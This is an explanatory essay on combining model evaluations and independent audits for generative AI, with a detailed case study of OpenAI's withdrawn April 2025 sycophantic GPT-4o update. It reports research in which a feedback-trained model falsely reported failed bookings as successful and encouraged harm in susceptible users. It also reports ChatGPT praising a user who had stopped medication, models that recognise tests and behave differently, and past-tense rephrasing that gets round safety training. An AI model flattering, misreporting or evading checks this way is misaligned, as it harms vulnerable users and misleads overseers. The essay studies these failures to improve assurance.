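# Combining Model Evaluations and Algorithm Audits to Assure Powerful Generative AI

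## What model evaluations and algorithm audits each show, and what each misses

Model evaluations and algorithm audits both check whether an artificial intelligence system is safe and works as its makers claim. A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. The company that built the model usually runs it before release, under conditions it chooses. In an algorithm audit, someone independent of the team that built a system examines the system and its effects against stated criteria. Auditors of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, mostly examine the system while people are using it.

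Model evaluations and algorithm audits both serve assurance, the process of gathering and checking evidence so that others can justifiably rely on a claim about a system. If the claim is that a coding model cannot help an amateur break into a power station, the evidence has to come mostly from tests, because waiting for a real attempt would be dangerous. Evidence that a chatbot does not encourage self-harm has to come largely from use, because people in distress will talk to it in ways that testers cannot fully predict.

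The difference between a model and a system also matters. The model is the trained network, and the system is the product around it, including its hidden instructions, filters, tools and users. For example, GPT 5.4 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. The developer trains the model, and the deployer offers a product built on it. OpenAI does both with ChatGPT, while a hospital that gives its doctors an assistant built on someone else's model is only a deployer.

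### Testing the model

The standard evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. At Stanford, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used one in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* to measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with whoever is talking to it. Each item pairs an online post, in which someone describes a conflict and asks who was in the wrong, with a rewritten version that reverses the moral roles. A model that sides with the writer of both versions is being sycophantic in at least one of them. Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* that benchmarks dominate largely because every model gets the same items, so anyone can repeat the test and compare scores. They also point out that a model can fit the test without getting better at the real task, and that scores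 on a fixed benchmark soon cluster near the top.

Red teaming is less rigid because people or programs play the attacker and adapt their attempts to the system in front of them. Red teams look for tricks such as putting a harmful request into the past tense, which can be enough to get round a model's safety training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts. But results vary with who is on the team, how many rounds they get and which tools the model has.

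Tests of dangerous capabilities look for specific abilities that could do great damage. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, set out the idea early. It pairs these tests with "alignment evaluations", which measure whether a model is inclined to use its abilities for harm. One dangerous capability is finding vulnerabilities in software. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real programs, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. In 2025, several developers added safeguards before releasing new models because they could not rule out, based on test results, that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

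### Auditing the process and the outcomes

A process audit examines how an organisation designed, built and runs a system. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried out such an audit on a tool that a public agency uses to allocate housing assistance. Reviewers interview everyone involved, from the agency's leaders to the people the tool affects, and grade each stage of the work against a rubric of good practice. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues do not claim that good process causes good results. An organisation could have clear responsibilities and complete documentation and still release a tool that treats people badly, so they also examine data, models and experimental results.

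An audit of outcomes directly examines what the system produces. For *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), researchers wrote 30 profiles of mental-health users, each combining a vulnerability with an intent. Another AI model played each profile in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. The auditors needed only the chatbots' replies from the companies.

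Those simulated patients follow a tradition of audit studies that *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups and researchers worked together to document racial discrimination. In the 1970s the federal housing department sponsored large studies in which real people went through the process of looking for a home, to see whether race changed their treatment. Later researchers sent employers fictitious résumés that varied the signals of race or gender. Algorithm auditors automated the method with "sock puppets", programs that impersonate users. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) dates the first papers of this kind to around 2013. Process audits draw more on accounting. Model testing has separate origins, with benchmarks coming from machine-learning research and red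 teaming from cybersecurity.

Partly for this reason, writers use these terms inconsistently. Vecchione and colleagues observe that people now call almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit. Kim and colleagues keep "audit" for checks on outcomes after deployment and use "assurance" for checks on process and outcomes throughout a system's life. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines evaluation as measuring any property of a model, a system or the organisation behind it; verification as confirming one particular claim; and an audit as a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of whether an organisation's information is accurate or its conduct meets a standard. It seems simplest to use "assurance" for all of these activities together and to let "audit" cover both process and outcomes. Running a test is then not an audit in itself, though an auditor may run tests, or check someone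 else's, to reach a judgment.

### What tests before release miss

A test covers only the failures someone thought of. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the field and found few safety tests for anything other than text, and none for several ethical and social risks. Most of the existing tests examined the model but not the setting in which people would use it. A clean result is also weak evidence of safety. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low, especially if the team had little access or money. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

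The product around a model also affects its results. Wang and colleagues measured this effect by sending identical prompts through the ordinary web pages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and through the application programming interface (API). The API lets software access a model directly, and testers often use it. The study covered seven systems and nine benchmarks. The researchers opened a fresh browser profile for each trial and switched off memory and, where they could, tools such as web search. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap between the API and the web page was about as large as the gap between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. The researchers then tried to reproduce the web behaviour through the API by adding publicly circulating versions of the companies' hidden instructions and changing the sampling and reasoning settings. This shifted some results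 but did not reliably close the gap.

Companies do not generally reveal exactly which version of a model answers on the website, so, as the researchers acknowledge, part of the gap may come from a different model rather than from the product around it. Either way, the problem is the same for anyone relying on the API score. The study also switched off many of the chatbot's product features, so ordinary use may differ more from test conditions than 3.4 points suggests.

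Systems and their users also change after testing. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day of its launch in 2016 after users got it to produce abusive messages. They add that companies racing to release models work on improving the scores everyone already reports, and that nobody gains much from finding out how a product behaves over a year. According to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), almost all existing assurance takes place at checkpoints before release, and little is in place to observe systems in use.

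### What audits of use miss

An audit of use begins when people are already exposed to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also object to giving outsiders access only after release, because they may find a dangerous ability, but the company will have already decided to release the model without their input.

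An audit also needs records, which are often poor. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an invented hospital case to show how much information an auditor might want. A vendor adapts a language model to draft assessments and plans from doctors' notes. Months after the rollout, the patient safety office notices a cluster of incidents involving late follow-up of abnormal results. To learn whether the assistant contributed, reviewers would have to know how often clinicians accepted its suggestions with few edits, what went into its training and testing, and who approved the move from a few early adopters to wider use. In many real deployments, this kind of information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

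Rare and severe failures are the hardest to detect with such an audit. If a failure occurs at a true rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that equal to 5% gives an upper limit for *p* of roughly 3/*n*. With 810 conversations, the size of the mental-health audit, a clean result is compatible with a failure in one conversation out of 270. Wang and colleagues cite a figure of more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. A failure a thousand times rarer than one in 270 would still reach over 3,000 of them weekly, even if each had only one conversation. Larger samples help with ordinary failures, but an audit can record a catastrophe only after it has happened, whereas a tester can set up the dangerous situation on purpose.

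Auditors also need to agree on what counts as a failure. A well-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that its false alarms fell disproportionately on Black defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score was equally reliable for each group. Both claims can be true. In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 100 people, of whom 50 in A and 20 in B will reoffend. The tool flags 50 people in A, 40 of them correctly, and 20 people in B, 16 of them correctly, so a flag is right 80% of the time in either group. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in A who would not have reoffended (20%), and only 4 of the 80 in B (5%). So whether the tool passes depends on which measure the auditor chose beforehand.

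Vadlamani and colleagues retell this dispute because they think generative AI is in a worse position. People can at least argue about formulas for fairness, while much safety work still relies on the assumption that people will know unsafe behaviour when they see it. They also note that one model serves both teachers planning lessons and programmers writing software, so a single overall rate can hide problems in one group of users, and that a company has to repair a live product quickly, without time to retrain the model from scratch. They propose treating auditing as a statistical problem. An auditor would state a constraint, continuously estimate how likely the system is to be violating it, report the uncertainty, and call for intervention once the risk passes a threshold. The proposal is attractive, but their worked examples are about fairness in systems that sort cases into categories,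 where an answer is right or wrong. Nobody has yet written an equivalent constraint for "does not worsen a user's delusions", and without one an auditor would have little to estimate.

People who advised the American government also disagreed about whether independent audits are even possible before criteria are agreed, as the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported in *AI System Evaluations* (2024). NTIA concluded that an audit should at least be able to validate a company's claims about performance, limitations and internal controls. Some commenters feared "audit-washing", in which a company passes a weak audit and advertises the result.

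### What a reviewer gets to see

How much a tester or auditor can establish depends on their access. The usual terms for levels of access come from software security. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adapted them to AI and added "outside-the-box" for access to a company's records.

| Access | What the reviewer can see or do | What it is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Probing behaviour; comparing products |
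| Grey-box | See some inner workings, such as the probabilities behind each word | More precise measurement; signs that a model is underperforming |
| White-box | Inspect the network's weights and internal signals, and retrain it | Bringing out abilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal |
| Outside-the-box | Read training details, source code, internal test results and logs | Checking the company's own account; tracing causes |

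*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. One advantage of this access is that an auditor can run the same procedure on many different systems without knowing how any of them works inside. The paper also counts it as an advantage that the results are bound to match how the system behaves in practice, but that holds only if the auditor queries the product people use. The mental-health audit sent its 810 conversations through APIs, and given Wang and colleagues' findings, its results may not closely match what a user would see on the website.

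Auditors sometimes get deeper access. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) reports that auditors of Rotterdam's welfare-fraud system could work with the model's parameters and learning goal, and that auditors of the hiring software pymetrics had grey-box access. Such access is rarer for leading generative models. The *Frontier AI Auditing* paper reports that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators were mostly limited to black-box access and almost never received training data or model internals.

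Charnock and colleagues add time to the list, since even generous access is of little use if it lasts only a few days. Two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The right version of the model also depends on the assessment. A released product refuses many requests, which can hide what the model can do, so a test of dangerous capabilities works best on a version without refusals. An audit of what users encounter needs the refusals and filters switched on.

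Vadlamani and colleagues list internal teams as having white-box access, trusted outside auditors grey-box, and independent researchers and ordinary users black-box. The people with the most access therefore tend to work for the company that wants to release the product, which creates a conflict of interest. A company can reduce this conflict somewhat by setting up its own audit department, separate from the developers, as *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends. The proposal covers reviews of the model, the system and the company's governance. It notes that model reviews give the strongest direct evidence on dangerous capabilities but cost the most and go out of date fastest. Both evaluations and audits can therefore be internal or external. For example, a company may bring in an external reviewer to test a model before release and have its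 own auditors examine the product afterwards.

### The argument for using both

Holistic AI, a company that sells audits, made an early and explicit case for combining evaluations and audits in *Operationalising Safety in Generative AI*, a February 2024 blog post by Siddhant Chatterjee. Chatterjee argues that benchmarks help only with known risks, and that red teams can find unknown ones but evaluations alone still lack independent oversight. Adapting a general model to a particular job also requires a new look at its risks in that setting. He therefore wants audits of governance, outcomes and particular applications to complement the tests. He recommends that, as evidence builds up, developers gradually increase a model's contact with the outside world and give external researchers more access. He also wants them to halt development at agreed red lines until their protections improve.

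Most of this holds up. The gap between the API and the website shows directly that a test score needs checking against the product. The commercial interest is clear at the end, where the post advertises Safeguard. Holistic AI describes Safeguard as an auditing product, but its listed functions include blocking leaks of personal information and countering malicious prompts. Software that filters a paying customer's output may be well worth having, but it doesn't meet the definition of an audit that Chatterjee gave a few paragraphs earlier, which requires an examination by an impartial outsider.

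The post's larger weakness is its lack of a procedure. Chatterjee wants audits at different stages of development but does not say who should carry out which check, which results are needed before the next step, or what records testers and auditors should share. The missing records matter most, because an auditor who finds a chatbot flattering its users may be unable to tell whether the model passed the developer's test for flattery, failed it and was released anyway, or was never tested for it. Holistic AI took the argument to the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum (IGF) later that year. *Operationalising safety ethics in LLMs* (2024), the IGF's listing for the session, announced a discussion of what integrating evaluations and audits would mean in practice.

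## A proposal for three linked layers of audit

A year before Chatterjee's post, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) published a more detailed plan in *Auditing large language models*. They propose separate audits of the company that develops a model, the model before release, and each product built on it. Each audit produces information that the other auditors need. To develop the plan, they reviewed 126 documents on AI auditing, held more than 20 interviews with auditors, developers, researchers and policymakers, and looked for the smallest set of audits that would cover the risks. Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024) later extended the plan to systems that generate images, audio and code, in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*.

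Mökander and colleagues propose several layers of audit because these models are so general. An auditor can check a radiology tool against the rules for radiology, but nobody has a complete set of rules for a model that thousands of companies will adapt to different jobs. Some audits therefore have to include open-ended questions about what could go wrong. The developer cannot foresee every product, and someone who examines only a finished product may never learn where the training data came from. Mökander and colleagues also want outsiders to carry out every audit, because a company under competitive pressure can ignore its own auditors. But they expect the developer to cooperate closely, since outsiders would otherwise lack access and know-how.

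### What each auditor examines

| Layer | Object | Main questions | Methods | Suitable auditor | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The company that develops the model | Does its risk management work? Who is responsible for what? | Reviewing internal documents and procedures, with access to staff | Someone who understands corporate governance | Full report to directors; extracts for regulators and deployers |
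| Model | The trained model and its data, before release | What can it do, and where does it fail? | Benchmarks, simulated attacks, analysis of training data | A specialist in testing models | Report on capabilities and limitations |
| Application | A product built on the model | Is its purpose lawful and within the permitted uses? Whom does it affect, and how? | Legal checks, trials in simulated settings, monitoring, interviews with users | Someone who knows the field of use | Public results, at least in summary; logs of effects |

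The governance auditor also compiles an audit trail, a dated record of the developer's design choices, training data and tests. This requires the most access of the three types of audit. Application auditors often need only ordinary access to the product and public documents.

A model audit is close to an ordinary model evaluation, except that an independent party does it. Mökander and colleagues suggest testing properties that relate to a known social risk, carry over into products, and can be measured with existing tools. The examples in the 2023 version of their proposal are performance, robustness to unexpected input, information security (how hard it is to extract training data) and truthfulness. They suggest TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 subject areas, for testing truthfulness, but warn that a good score does not mean the model will be truthful in a specialised field.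 The 2024 version drops truthfulness. Neither version includes dangerous capabilities, although auditors can add them.

Model auditors should look for bias in the training data, but what counts as unjust discrimination depends on the setting and the country, so it has to be judged in the application audit. That audit has two parts. A functionality audit compares the product's purpose with the law and with the uses the developer permits. An impact audit examines only the product's effects on people, regardless of its purpose or design, first in trials before launch and then continuously. Mökander and colleagues would make governance and model audits compulsory for all developers but use application audits more selectively.

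### A hiring tool in all three audits

Suppose that a developer sells access to a general language model, and a recruitment firm uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The governance auditor finds that the developer permits this use only if a human recruiter reviews each ranking, and also arranges for the model auditor to see the training data. The model auditor then finds that the model performs poorly on résumés in unusual formats, and records this as a limitation. From these findings, the application auditor knows to ask whether recruiters really review the rankings and what the firm has done about unusual résumés, questions the auditor might not have thought of otherwise.

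The auditor needs new experiments for the impact audit, and recent studies of hiring suggest what to try. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) tested five models on matched résumés. Each model played either a senior HR expert or an ordinary recruiter who often relies on intuition under time pressure and has no formal training in avoiding bias. The study included these roles because earlier work had found that an assigned role can bring out biases that a model does not show when asked directly. A developer who tests a model without an assigned role could therefore find no bias, even if the model discriminates once the recruitment firm tells it to act as a recruiter.

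The firm's own precautions need testing too. The firm might remove names from the résumés, but *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that changing only the line listing the applicant's languages affected the results. Across 98 jobs that did not explicitly require any language, the version with a language associated with Chinese applicants had the highest success rate in all four models. The firm might instead tell the model to ignore names and gender, but when *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tried this with Japanese-style résumés, all five models still favoured women.

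An auditor should also check whether the tool can do the job. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), researchers submitted a service worker's résumé for a post as finance director. They had filled it with financial terms used senselessly, such as a mention of overhearing conversations about working capital. A tool that rates this applicant highly is useless even if it treats every group equally.

In the plan, the developer then uses the application auditor's logs to redesign the model and update its model card, a document describing the model's uses and limits. The governance auditor receives impact reports and failure analyses, and checks that the developer has a way of acting on them. For instance, if the instruction to ignore gender fails, the recruitment firm may have no good remedy, but the developer could add a warning to the model card and put matched résumés into the tests for its next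 model. The governance auditor would ask to see both at the next audit.

### Who has to share results

Mökander and colleagues acknowledge several limits. It is hard to design scores that actually measure concepts such as robustness and truthfulness. No established institutions exist to do the audits. Private auditors depend on the goodwill of the companies that pay them, while a government agency might be more independent but slower. Audits cannot address some harms, such as the loss of translators' jobs, which call for political reform. In the 2024 version, they add that a fixed procedure will go out of date as systems become more autonomous.

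They also set aside the questions of who should do the audits and how to make sure that anyone acts on the results. I think the second omission is more serious, because the plan depends on companies sharing information, but nothing in it requires the recruitment firm's auditor and the developer's testers to exchange results.

 

Firms and developers may also have incentives to keep audit results private. If a recruitment firm's auditor finds bias, the firm has a reason to withhold the details, because rejected applicants could use them in court. The developer may prefer not to publish test results that competitors or plaintiffs could use. Mökander and colleagues want application auditors to publish at least a summary, but a developer could not reproduce the problem from a summary alone. It would also need the exact version of the model, the instructions the firm gave it, and the test résumés.

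Audits are less likely to detect discrimination when employers do not share their results. Suppose the tool shortlists 20% of applicants from one group and 17% of equally qualified applicants from another. An employer with 500 real applicants from each group has a slightly under one in four chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. If six such employers pooled their records, the chance would be about 85%. Auditors can help by submitting any number of invented résumés, but those do not show what happened to actual applicants. A single employer's audit can also miss harm that builds up across the market. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that biases shared by different models lead to unequal rates of exclusion across hiring as a whole.

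As a partial remedy, Mökander and colleagues suggest that developers make access to a model conditional on an application audit. A developer that serves its model through an API could enforce this by cutting off customers who don't comply, though Mökander and colleagues concede in the 2024 version that the developer might lose some customers. The condition would be much harder to enforce for a model that anyone can download. It also requires only that an audit take place, so the contract would need further terms requiring each side to share its results with the other. Laws can leave the same gap. New York City's Local Law 144, which Mökander and colleagues cite, requires independent audits of companies that use AI to inform employment decisions, but requiring an audit does not ensure that the developer receives the findings.

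Better records would make an exchange easier. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* describes a design in which each company keeps its own log, and every entry includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one so that later tampering can be detected. The researchers built a small working version of the logging software. A company that does not want to share its log can publish a signed reference to an entry, with a few harmless details such as the model version. The recruitment firm's auditor could then confirm that the developer had logged a test of this exact version, without reading the developer's files. This solves the problem of matching records across companies, but an auditor trying to explain a biased ranking would still need to know what the test found, and the developer decides whether to share that.

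### Moving the audits inside the developer

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023), a co-author of the three-layer plan, looked for better coordination within the company. An internal audit function is a team that checks whether a company's risk management works and reports to the board, independently of senior management. Schuett borrows the Three Lines Model, common in banking. The first line builds and sells the products and is responsible for their risks. The second line gives expert support and challenges the first. Internal audit is the third line and takes no direct part in operations. The chief risk officer reports the size of the risks to the board, and the head of internal audit advises it on how far to trust that report.

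For model evaluations, this would mean asking which capabilities the developer never tested and whether laboratory results predict behaviour in use. Internal auditors could also sit in when the people who built a model interpret its evaluation results. Schuett wants developers to have their various reviewers use the same terms and thresholds, and to help outside evaluators share their protocols and results. As of 2024, no leading developer seemed to have an internal audit function. Schuett expects one to slow decisions down. He also warns that executives often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, and that few people know both AI and auditing. External auditors would therefore still be necessary.

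In December 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* developed this idea further and rearranged the layers. Governance review remains, with more attention to the board and to release decisions. Model review concentrates on dangerous capabilities and on whether refusals and filters withstand attack. System review replaces the application layer and covers the developer's own controls around the model: how it protects the model's weights, who can use unreleased models, whether monitoring detects misuse, and how staff respond to incidents. The paper compares the levels by cost, how much they delay releases, and how quickly their findings go out of date.

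| Level of review | Cost | Disruption to releases | Speed at which assurance decays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | High | High | High |
| System | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Low | Low | Low |
| All three combined | High | Medium | Low |

These ratings are judgments, but the reasons for them are mostly convincing. Model review needs scarce specialists and may delay a release. Its findings can also soon become obsolete as people find new ways around safeguards. Developers that already bring in outside evaluators have much of the necessary infrastructure, so the extra cost may be smaller for them. System review can use ordinary IT and security auditors, and the controls it examines change more slowly. It can show whether the company would notice an attack on the model's safeguards, but not how often such attacks succeed.

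Governance review is cheap because it relies mainly on interviews and documents, but its findings can be badly wrong about what happens in practice. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, yet it left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Combining the levels costs the most, but the assurance lasts longer because a check at one level can reveal a failure at another.

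The low rate of decay for governance looks optimistic for companies that grow this fast. The paper mentions that Anthropic had doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and that new teams and reporting lines can depart from established processes well before the next audit. It recommends annual audits for governance and the more stable controls, automated checks for controls that need constant monitoring, and more frequent reviews of models where the risk is high or something has gone wrong. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, which is about half of the roughly 110 days that the paper gives as the time between major releases.

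An internal audit team has a large advantage over the separate auditors of the 2023 plan because it can in principle see everything inside the company. One of the paper's sample checks compares digital fingerprints of the model that evaluators tested and the model that the company released. In a sample audit finding, the company deleted incident logs before anyone could investigate, and the paper suggests keeping flagged conversations for longer, for example 90 days. The fingerprint check and the longer retention would both help connect a test result with what later happened in use.

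The paper links its proposal to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code agree to assign responsibility for assessing how they manage the most serious risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. An internal audit team may do this assessment, but the code doesn't require it. According to the European Commission, the code is voluntary, and its safety chapter is relevant only to a limited number of providers of the most advanced models. The recruitment firm in the example would not be one of them, and the developer's internal auditors would have no automatic right to see the firm's records.

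## The flattering GPT-4o update that passed its tests in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so no contract or rivalry kept test results from the people who needed them, as one might between a recruitment firm and its supplier. The update still got through the company's checks. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* gave a short first explanation, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, described each check.

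### Release and withdrawal

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began rolling out the new version on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained right away. CNN (2025) reported that they shared screenshots of over-the-top praise, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected worse cases. One user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

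OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, they deleted a line telling the model to "match the user's vibe" and added one against "sycophantic flattery". On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. An OpenAI model designer said publicly that the original system prompt had unintended effects, so the fault may have lain partly in the prompt rather than the model itself.

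The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored after the rollback was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that staff called the withdrawn version HH and the restored one, from late March, GG. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose the gains in mathematics, science and coding. In March, Altman and other leaders had also received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe.

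### What each check showed

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the highest-scoring candidates |
| Expert trial use, or "vibe checks" | Staff who know OpenAI's rules for model behaviour talk to the model at length | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
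| A/B test | A small share of users gets the new version, and OpenAI compares their ratings, preferences and usage with other users' | Users preferred it and returned more often |

Of these checks, OpenAI describes only the safety evaluations as able to block a launch. Tests for hallucination and deception mostly served to track progress. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but its release process included no test for sycophancy.

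An A/B test is a form of staged release, so a failure reaches only a few users. It can also provide evidence that a laboratory test cannot, because people bring their own questions to the actual product. But the company learns only about what it chooses to measure. A user whom ChatGPT has just flattered may well press thumbs-up and come back the next day. If an update pleases 98 users in 100 but deepens the delusions of the other two, the average rating can still rise.

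Accounts of the experts' warning differ. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion was never included in the formal testing record. OpenAI had to weigh these concerns against good results elsewhere. It launched the model because trial users liked it, and later called that the wrong decision.

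### How approval can reward flattery

OpenAI trains a ChatGPT model by having it imitate good answers and then applying reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

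A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.8. If ratings make up a quarter of the total reward, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.725 against 0.65. If they make up half, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.70 against 0.65. The order switches when ratings pass 40% of the total, so two changes that each move a quarter of the weight towards approval could pass when tested separately but fail when combined.

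Researchers had already seen warning signs. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that matching a user's views was among the best predictors of which reply human raters preferred. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to report that a booking had succeeded when its booking tool had failed, because users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% of users who rewarded this, while treating the others properly. The researchers had written hints of gullibility into those users' descriptions, which probably made them easier to pick out than real people. Even so, the manipulative models often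 scored little worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than before this training.

Newer evidence suggests that human approval is only part of the cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) applied three sycophancy benchmarks to three open models after each stage of training. Before any training on human preferences, the models already scored at least 92% as high for sycophancy as they did after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The models were small, and the study did not test live ratings from a product like ChatGPT, so OpenAI's explanation may still be right about HH. But removing the new signal would probably not have removed all the flattery, which fits what Altman said about GG.

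It also matters whose approval is measured. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examined three datasets of human choices between replies. Overall, people favoured the more agreeable reply only slightly, and often when the user was right. The exception most relevant to ChatGPT is Chatbot Arena, a website where ordinary users vote on replies to their own messages. When users there made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, they preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. In a dataset designed to capture diverse values, people preferred the less agreeable reply slightly more often, by 2.3 points.

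### What an independent audit would have caught

OpenAI's failure to measure flattery would have been the easiest for an outsider to catch. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, already included a rule against sycophancy. Public test sets also existed, as Georgetown Law points out, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. An auditor could have sent the same messages to ChatGPT before and after the update. If the share of flattering replies had risen from 20% to 30%, about 300 replies from each version would have given an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. With a prepared test and an automated grader, this would have taken hours, so the auditor might have raised the alarm on Friday or Saturday.

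This assumes that someone was testing every day. HH was in general use for about four days, so a one-day monthly audit would have had roughly a one in seven chance of falling in that period. OpenAI also admits that it said too little about the changes in its release notes, which would have made it harder for an auditor to know when to retest. An auditor with access to the A/B test could have caught the problem before the full release. One with access to samples of real conversations might have noticed the trouble in March, when OpenAI's own investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material but not for psychological distress.

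Steven Adler (2025), who had led OpenAI's dangerous-capability testing, asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* what sycophancy tests would have shown if the company had run them. HH flattered users so blatantly that even a simple test would probably have detected it. But the results of Williams and colleagues suggest that a model that flatters only susceptible people could pass such a test. HH would also have looked like a smaller problem than it was when compared with GG, which was already too flattering.

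By asking what happens when expert testers object to a release, process auditors could have found long before April that the testers' warnings carried no formal weight. An audit of use would have missed this weakness because it does not show in ChatGPT's replies. Georgetown Law's brief raises similar open questions about who approved the update, what score it needed, and which internal reports had described sycophancy. Schuett's internal audit team would have been well placed to ask them.

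A tester's warning could oblige the company to run a quick test of the specific concern before release. The 300-reply comparison would have taken OpenAI very little work, and it would have given the people deciding on the launch a number to set beside the A/B results. Giving every tester a veto would not be a good solution, since "it feels off" is vague and people often dislike a change at first.

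The good A/B result added little independent evidence, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then judged it by users' approval. An outside auditor with a separate measure of flattery could have found within a day or two that the two results conflicted. Explaining the conflict would have required OpenAI's training records, and probably more time. Even OpenAI's staff, with full access, could offer only an early assessment on 2 May.

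### The changes OpenAI promised

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to approve model behaviour explicitly before each launch. Problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception could now block a release, even if the A/B test looked good. The company also said it would give more weight to expert trial use, add an "alpha" phase for volunteers in some cases, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

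These promises address the missing test and the ignored warning fairly directly, although OpenAI did not say who could block a launch or how strong a warning had to be to stop one. They do less to fix the faulty measure of success. In its first account, OpenAI said it would put more weight on long-term satisfaction, but a person can be satisfied for months with a chatbot that reinforces a delusion. Volunteers for an alpha phase may also differ from the people most at risk.

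Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for independent verification. In August the company released GPT-5, which was less validating of users. Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found that it recognised mental-health problems better than GPT-4o but still missed harmful patterns across long conversations. OpenAI still faced commercial pressure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

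### Flattery in later models

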